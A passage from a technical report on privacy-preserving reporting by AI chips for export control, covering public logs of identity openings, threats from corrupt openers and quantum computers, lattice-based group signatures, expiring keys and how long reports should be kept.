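A public log of openings could combine Ryan's devices with the sealed entries that Frankle and colleagues propose. The timing below is one possible option.

| What becomes public | When | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to the report and its court approval, the power used (opening, tracing or denial) and the date secrecy ends | Before the openers decrypt | Witnesses check that no entry disappears, and the court matches entries to its own approvals |
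| The report's hash, the reason for suspicion and the openers who agreed | When secrecy ends | Operators search their own copies of reports, and openers check that they did agree |
| Whether the chip had been diverted, and whether anyone was charged | When the case closes | Legislators, host states and journalists |

The log would omit the owner's name, since the owner receives notice separately. It should also omit exact locations, because even a country's name would identify the operator if that country had only one data centre.

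A suspect can learn something even from a sealed entry. If one appears an hour after a smuggled chip reports from a forbidden country, the smuggler can guess what it concerns. Frankle and colleagues mention that a criminal group in a low-crime area might similarly be alerted by learning that a local judge has approved surveillance. They suggest letting a higher court post on the judge's behalf. Openers could instead publish a fixed number of entries each week, say 20, and fill the unused places with blanks that nobody can distinguish from real entries until the secrecy ends. Urgent cases would need a daily batch.

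Delays need limits too, or secret openings would be forgotten, as Judge Smith's orders were. A court should have to approve each extension, and the log should record it. Every opener should keep the random number that unseals the entry, so that an agency can't hide an embarrassing case by losing the number. The openers could also refuse new requests from an agency whose disclosures are overdue.

Published wiretap statistics are a precedent for the totals. The administrative office of the American federal courts reports every year on wiretap orders, including how many each state issued and for which offences. Blaze used these reports to test the claim that encryption was defeating investigators. But Frankle and colleagues think these reports and the voluntary figures from technology companies show only the faintest outlines of surveillance.

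The most useful figure for chips would be the share of openings that turned out to be justified, because it would show how often the openers had exposed an honest operator. The record should also count refused requests, urgent openings and extensions of secrecy. Kohlweiss and Miers describe how the authority can prove one such figure. If all the certificates' encryption keys are in a public ledger, the authority can prove in zero knowledge that, say, fewer than 1 per cent of them allow secret tracing, without revealing which.

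### Openings outside the log

None of this catches a corrupt quorum whose members have their key shares outside the logging devices. They can open a report on a private computer, and the log will contain no entry and still pass every check. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own system, where an agency and a company can collude and post nothing. They leave it to judges to ask for the missing documentation when the data is presented as evidence. That would deter prosecutors but not spies, who never go to court. An investigator could also use the name from the report to find other evidence and present only that.

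Secure hardware is the strongest remedy because an opener who wants to cheat would have to break into its own device. It works only if the shares have never existed outside the five devices and the devices have no flaw in common.

Separating duties also makes secret openings harder. A secret opening requires a copy of the report as well as five shares, and finding the owner's name also requires the chip registry. The bodies that keep the reports and the registry could each demand an inclusion proof before handing anything over. This check wouldn't stop a government that has its own copies, and keeping copies of the registry in several countries would let each of those countries bypass it.

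Whistleblowers could expose a conspiracy that leaves nothing in the log, since at least five openers and probably some of their staff would know about it. They might also have evidence to leak. In threshold decryption, only the holder of a share can produce the proof that its partial answer is correct, so a leaked proof for a report with no log entry would be strong evidence against that opener. Conspirators could leave the proofs out, but then they couldn't tell if one of them had given a false answer. Rewards like those in the Stop Stealing our Chips Act could also apply to tips about unlogged openings.

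A penalty deters less when the chance of being caught is low. If an opener faces a $10 million fine but has a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost is $200,000, which a competitor might pay to learn when a large training run ended. Penalties would work better against companies and individual officials than against governments, because a state that ordered its own openers to decrypt in secret would be unlikely to prosecute them for obeying.

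Even when a log exposes an abuse, someone has already learned the name. Green and colleagues say that abuse can still happen in their system, and aim to detect it quickly enough to replace the keys before it goes further. Kohlweiss and Miers say that an attacker who controls the authority in their scheme can read everything until someone notices. They advise against such systems where security matters most, unless the alternative is escrow without accountability or no encryption at all.

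A cap on openings would also prevent some of the harm. If each opener's device allowed only ten requests a day, five corrupt openers using those devices could open at most 300 reports in a month, out of the 72 million the example fleet files. But neither the cap nor the log would work against openers who had copied their shares out of the devices.

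## Whether archived reports stay anonymous

Anyone who copies chip reports in 2027 could decrypt the identities inside them if a new attack on the encryption is found in 2040. Security specialists call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". A way to forge reports, if found in 2040, would do harm only until verifiers stopped accepting signatures of that kind, which they could do the same day. The forger could not change what chips had reported in 2027.

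Someone could still confuse old cases by forging a report and dating it 2027. To prevent this, the verifier could enter a hash of each day's reports in a transparency log, and courts could reject any report the log did not cover. No similar precaution protects an encrypted identity once someone has a copy of it.

### Recovering the opening key from the public key

The opening key in the scheme of Boneh and colleagues is a pair of exponents, $k_1$ and $k_2$. A large quantum computer could calculate them efficiently from the public key with Shor's algorithm.

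An attacker would run the quantum computer twice, once for each exponent, and could then open every report on an ordinary computer. At the speed assumed earlier, opening ten years of reports from the example fleet would take about a day on 100 processor cores.

Splitting the key among seven openers or refreshing their shares does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never contacts an opener or uses a share. The attack also leaves no record in the log.

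*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes similar attacks on cryptocurrencies, in which a single quantum computation on fixed public values yields a secret that people can then use or sell without a quantum computer.

The attacker would still need the registry to turn identities into company names, but could sort the archive by chip without it.

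### How large a machine the attack needs

A quantum computer's basic units, physical qubits, make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many of them into each reliable logical qubit. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve would take 18 to 23 minutes and at most 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, built from fewer than 500,000 physical ones. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits were nearly 20 times higher.

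Coordinates on the BLS12-381 curve are 381 bits long, which makes some parts of the computation 50 per cent larger. Babbush and colleagues did not estimate this case in detail, but they expect that the first machines able to break 256-bit curves will also be able to break this one.

They kept their circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they have them. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that an independent, openly published design needing comparable resources followed in June 2026. By late July, entrants in an open contest had cut the resources needed for the main step by more than half, by the contest's own measure, though the two figures are calculated under different rules.

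Other estimates differ because they assume different circuits and hardware. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025) estimates about 4,300 logical qubits for another 256-bit curve, with the qubits arranged on a flat grid. *Brace for impact* (2025) lists a 2023 estimate of 126,133 physical qubits and about nine hours using "cat qubits", which suppress one kind of error in hardware.

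Speed matters much less for attacking an archive than for stealing a payment in progress. Babbush and colleagues say that some types of quantum computer are 100 to 1,000 times slower than the type they assumed. At that speed, finding each exponent would take between 30 hours and 16 days, which is no obstacle to an attacker who has already waited years.

Today's quantum computers have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, according to Żarski and colleagues. The attack therefore needs a machine at least 100 times larger, with error correction that works at that scale. The estimates don't predict when anyone will build one. Under a European Union roadmap from June 2025, member states should start moving to quantum-resistant cryptography by the end of 2026, finish for high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and move as many systems as feasible by 2035.

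Meeting those dates would not protect earlier reports. If the example fleet started in January 2027 with elliptic-curve encryption and switched at the end of 2030, it would leave about 3.5 billion vulnerable reports. If each report had to stay secret for ten years, all of them would be safe only if nobody built the machine before the end of 2040.

Many reports would not need ten years of secrecy. After several years, a competitor would gain little from learning when a training run ended, and operators will have retired most of the chips. Records of where a country kept its computing capacity, or of dealings between companies, could stay sensitive for longer.

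### Why an opening key rules out permanent anonymity

Changing the mathematics can make the attack harder, but it can't make reports anonymous forever. Let $pk$ be the public key, $sk$ the opening key and $\sigma$ a report. A reliable scheme has to name the true signer whichever opening key its setup happened to produce. So for any other opening key $sk'$ that matches the same public key,

$$\text{Open}(sk', \sigma) = \text{Open}(sk, \sigma)$$

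An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible opening key, keep the first one that matches $pk$, and use it to open the report. This works against elliptic-curve schemes, quantum-resistant schemes, and keys that nobody ever assembled in one place. Good encryption makes the search impractical, but the archive still contains the chip's identity in encrypted form.

Under everlasting anonymity, even this attacker learns nothing. Openers could still identify chips, but only if they held information that was not in the archive and that nobody could calculate from it.

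### Keeping the identity out of the archive

A chip could keep its archived reports anonymous by leaving its identity out of them. For each report, it would split its identity into seven shares using Shamir's method and send one share to each of seven openers, along with a random label. The report would contain only the label. To open it, five openers would look up the label and combine their shares. An attacker with the whole archive and four openers' records would learn nothing about the chip's identity, however powerful their computer.

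The verifier would also need to know that the chip had shared its real identity. The chip could prove this using Pedersen commitments, which fix a number without revealing it. With the small numbers used earlier, a chip commits to identity $m$ by picking a random $r$ and publishing $2^m \cdot 13^r \bmod 23$. Identity 4 with $r = 3$ gives 8, and so does identity 9 with $r = 7$. For every possible identity, exactly one $r$ gives 8, so even unlimited computing power cannot show which identity the chip used.

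Someone who knows that $13 = 2^7$ can find these alternatives and claim to have committed to another identity. As Babbush and colleagues explain, a quantum computer could therefore let someone change the number they claim to have committed to in a Pedersen commitment, but it could not reveal the original number, whereas it could reveal what ElGamal encryption hides. The Pedersen weakness is less harmful for an archive, since cheating chips could exploit it only in reports they file after such a computer exists.

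The report would contain five commitments, which take up 240 bytes on BLS12-381, and a proof that they match a valid credential. Each opener would check its share against the commitments. A share and its label take up about 80 bytes, so each opener would store about 70 gigabytes a year for the example fleet.

Running the system would be harder than storing the data, because the openers would have to be online for every report. If the verifier required receipts from all seven, one opener's outage would stop the fleet from reporting. If it accepted five receipts and the chip had reached only five openers, the report could not be opened if any of them lost its record.

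A chip's deliveries to the openers also need protection, because someone who recorded its deliveries to five openers and later decrypted them would learn its identity. Litecoin, a cryptocurrency, has a similar weakness in its private payments, which use Pedersen commitments. Babbush and colleagues point out that a quantum attacker could still learn the amounts, because Litecoin protects the commitments' random numbers with a key exchange that such an attacker can break.

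Only a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, would remove this danger completely. But an opener that recognised a pad could identify the chip using it, so someone would have to shuffle the pads before the chips received them. Cryptographers would still need to work out the details of this sketch and prove the design secure.

### Group signatures that resist quantum computers

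A less ambitious option is to encrypt identities with a scheme that no known quantum algorithm can efficiently break. Most research uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A common lattice method, learning with errors, hides a secret by adding small random errors to equations that would otherwise reveal it.

Tran and colleagues use this method for tracing. Each report contains a tag $t = Mx + e$, where $x$ is the chip's tracing token, $M$ is a fresh set of random numbers and $e$ is a set of small errors. For example, suppose the token is 7, $M = (5, 12, 20)$ and $e = (1, -1, 0)$. Modulo 23, the tag is $(13, 14, 2)$. Someone with the right token can subtract $7M$ from the tag and recover the small errors. With the wrong token, 4, the result is $(-7, -11, -9)$, and these numbers are too large to be the errors. Real tokens are long lists of numbers, so nobody can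 try them all.

Tran and colleagues describe their scheme as the first traceable signature with complete security against quantum computers. An earlier lattice scheme gave a member the same tag in every signature, so anyone could link that member's signatures. Tran and colleagues' efficiency analysis gives growth rates but no running times or sizes in kilobytes. Doubling the security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme is to break, makes a signature more than eight times as long.

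They put the best lattice-based group signatures, which don't offer tracing tokens, at a few hundred kilobytes for about a million members. A scheme based on error-correcting codes, from *Provably Secure Group Signature Schemes from Code-Based Assumptions* (Ezerman, Lee and colleagues, 2019), needed 2.39 megabytes for 65,536 members, and interpolating between the paper's figures gives about 3 megabytes for 100,000. Tran and colleagues cite a newer code-based scheme that needs about half a megabyte for a billion members.

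The table compares storage for the example fleet's 2.4 million daily reports and takes "a few hundred kilobytes" to mean 300.

| Signature | Size | Storage per day | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues, pairing-based | 336 bytes | 0.8 GB | 0.29 TB |
| Best lattice-based schemes | 300 KB | 720 GB | 263 TB |
| Newer code-based scheme | 500 KB | 1.2 TB | 438 TB |
| Ezerman and colleagues, code-based | 3 MB | 7.2 TB | 2,600 TB |

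A lattice-based archive would be about 900 times larger than a pairing-based one, but a government could afford it. Each chip would send only 300 kilobytes an hour. It's less clear how long a chip's small security processor would need to compute a lattice-based signature.

The lack of practical threshold opening is a bigger problem. Tran and colleagues' scheme has a single opening authority, as does Ezerman and colleagues'. Cryptographers know how to split lattice decryption among several parties, but each opener's partial answer contains small errors that could gradually reveal its share of the decryption key. The openers therefore have to hide these errors under much larger random ones. Tolerating the added errors requires larger numbers, which makes signatures even longer. The openers would also need a new kind of proof that each partial answer is correct.

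Quantum-resistant schemes might fail too. Żarski and colleagues report that the designers of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, withdrew it from NIST's standards competition in July 2026 after researchers found a serious attack. HAWK had already passed two rounds of evaluation. NIST's three published quantum-resistant standards cover key exchange and ordinary signatures but not group signatures.

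A cautious design could mask each identity twice, with elliptic-curve encryption and lattice encryption, so an attacker would have to break both. The membership credentials could use pairings until a quantum threat was close, because forgery matters only while verifiers accept the signatures. But each chip would have to prove that its lattice-encrypted identity matched its pairing-based credential, and that proof might take up much of the space the pairings saved.

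Quantum-resistant encryption of the connection between chip and verifier is much easier to add. Żarski and colleagues conclude that systems can use it now with little overhead. It would keep eavesdroppers from building their own archives, but the verifier would still have an archive.

### Stolen shares, old registries and new governments

Thieves could de-anonymize the archive without a quantum computer by stealing five of the seven shares. At the 10 per cent yearly risk of theft assumed earlier, the chance that they have at least five after ten years is about 54 per cent if nobody refreshes the shares. Refreshing them every year lowers that chance to about 0.2 per cent, provided the openers also destroy their old backups.

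Old copies of the chip registry are dangerous for a similar reason, because they link any identities decrypted later to owners' names. But investigators need these copies, since the current registry lists the wrong owner if a chip has changed hands since it sent a report. The registry's keeper could store dated versions and encrypt each one under a key that expires along with the opening key for the same period.

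A change of government can give the opening key to people operators never agreed to trust. In the allied arrangement described earlier, the United States needs the help of three of the other five holders. Suppose three of them would refuse to help it identify a competitor's chips. An election that changed the position of one of those three would create a quorum that could open every report since the scheme began. Operators would have filed those reports under an earlier government, possibly with different promises about their use.

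### Opening keys that expire

To limit these risks, the openers could generate an independent key every month and delete their shares of it after two years. A stolen monthly key would expose about 73 million reports instead of the whole archive. The openers would have to hold 12 key-generation sessions a year, and each chip would need the new public key before the month began. A chip without the new key could not file a valid report until it received the key.

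Deletion works even if some openers secretly keep their shares. Under a 5-of-7 threshold, only three openers have to delete theirs, because the remaining four can't form a quorum. Nobody can prove that an opener kept no copy, but deletion is more credible if the shares have never left secure devices, which can erase them and sign a statement saying so.

The monthly keys must also be independent. If the openers derived them all from one master key, anyone who kept the master key could recreate the deleted ones. Forward-secure encryption avoids this because each month's private key can be used to compute later keys but not earlier ones. Openers who wanted a two-year window would keep the key from two years ago and derive the later ones from it.

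Deleting an elliptic-curve key gives little protection from quantum computers. Five years of monthly keys contain 120 secret exponents, which a quantum computer could calculate in 46 hours at 23 minutes each. Babbush and colleagues describe the same problem in Zcash, a cryptocurrency whose older private payments depended on people destroying a secret created during setup. A quantum computer could recalculate that secret from the published values. Expiring keys therefore need quantum-resistant encryption to protect old reports from such attacks. In the design that keeps identities out of the archive, deleting enough shares would permanently destroy the information.

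When a case is pending, the openers can move a single report's encrypted identity to a newer key without revealing the identity, so they needn't keep the whole month's key. In the earlier ElGamal example, the old private key was 7 and the report contained $(9, 18)$, which hid identity 16. Let the new private key be 3 and its public key 8. The openers jointly remove the old mask and apply a new one, using random numbers that add up to 2. The result is $(4, 12)$. Modulo 23, the new mask is $4^3 = 18$, and dividing 12 by 18 gives 16 again. Each opener would prove that it followed the steps, and the court's approval would list the reports to move.

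### Deleting the reports

Verifiers could also delete old reports and keep only totals. No future computer can de-anonymize a deleted report, but other people may have copies. Destroying the opening key protects those copies too, as long as nobody breaks the encryption, so a scheme should both delete the reports and destroy the key.

This disadvantages investigators who discover a diversion late. In the table, discovery is assumed to take a year on average, and an undiscovered diversion has the same chance of being found every month. The one-year average is invented, because nobody has published figures for chips.

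| Reports and keys kept for | Reports a corrupt quorum could open | Diversions discovered too late |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 216 million | 78% |
| 2 years | 1.75 billion | 14% |
| 5 years | 4.4 billion | 0.7% |

On these figures, 90 days is too short to be useful. Extending the limit from two years to five would save about 13 per cent of cases, but expose two and a half times as many reports. If discoveries usually took three years, a two-year limit would lose about half the cases, so officials should measure how long discoveries take before they set the limit.

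A smuggler who knew the limit could store chips unused until the reports showing where they came from had expired. Waiting two years would be expensive, though, because AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear.

A short limit harms tracing more than opening because it removes the older history of every chip. The law could require operators to keep their own records of when each chip arrived and left. An honest first buyer could then show when it sold the chip and to whom, even after the openers had destroyed the key. A smuggler would not keep such records, but investigators could at least get the customer's name from the smuggler's supplier.
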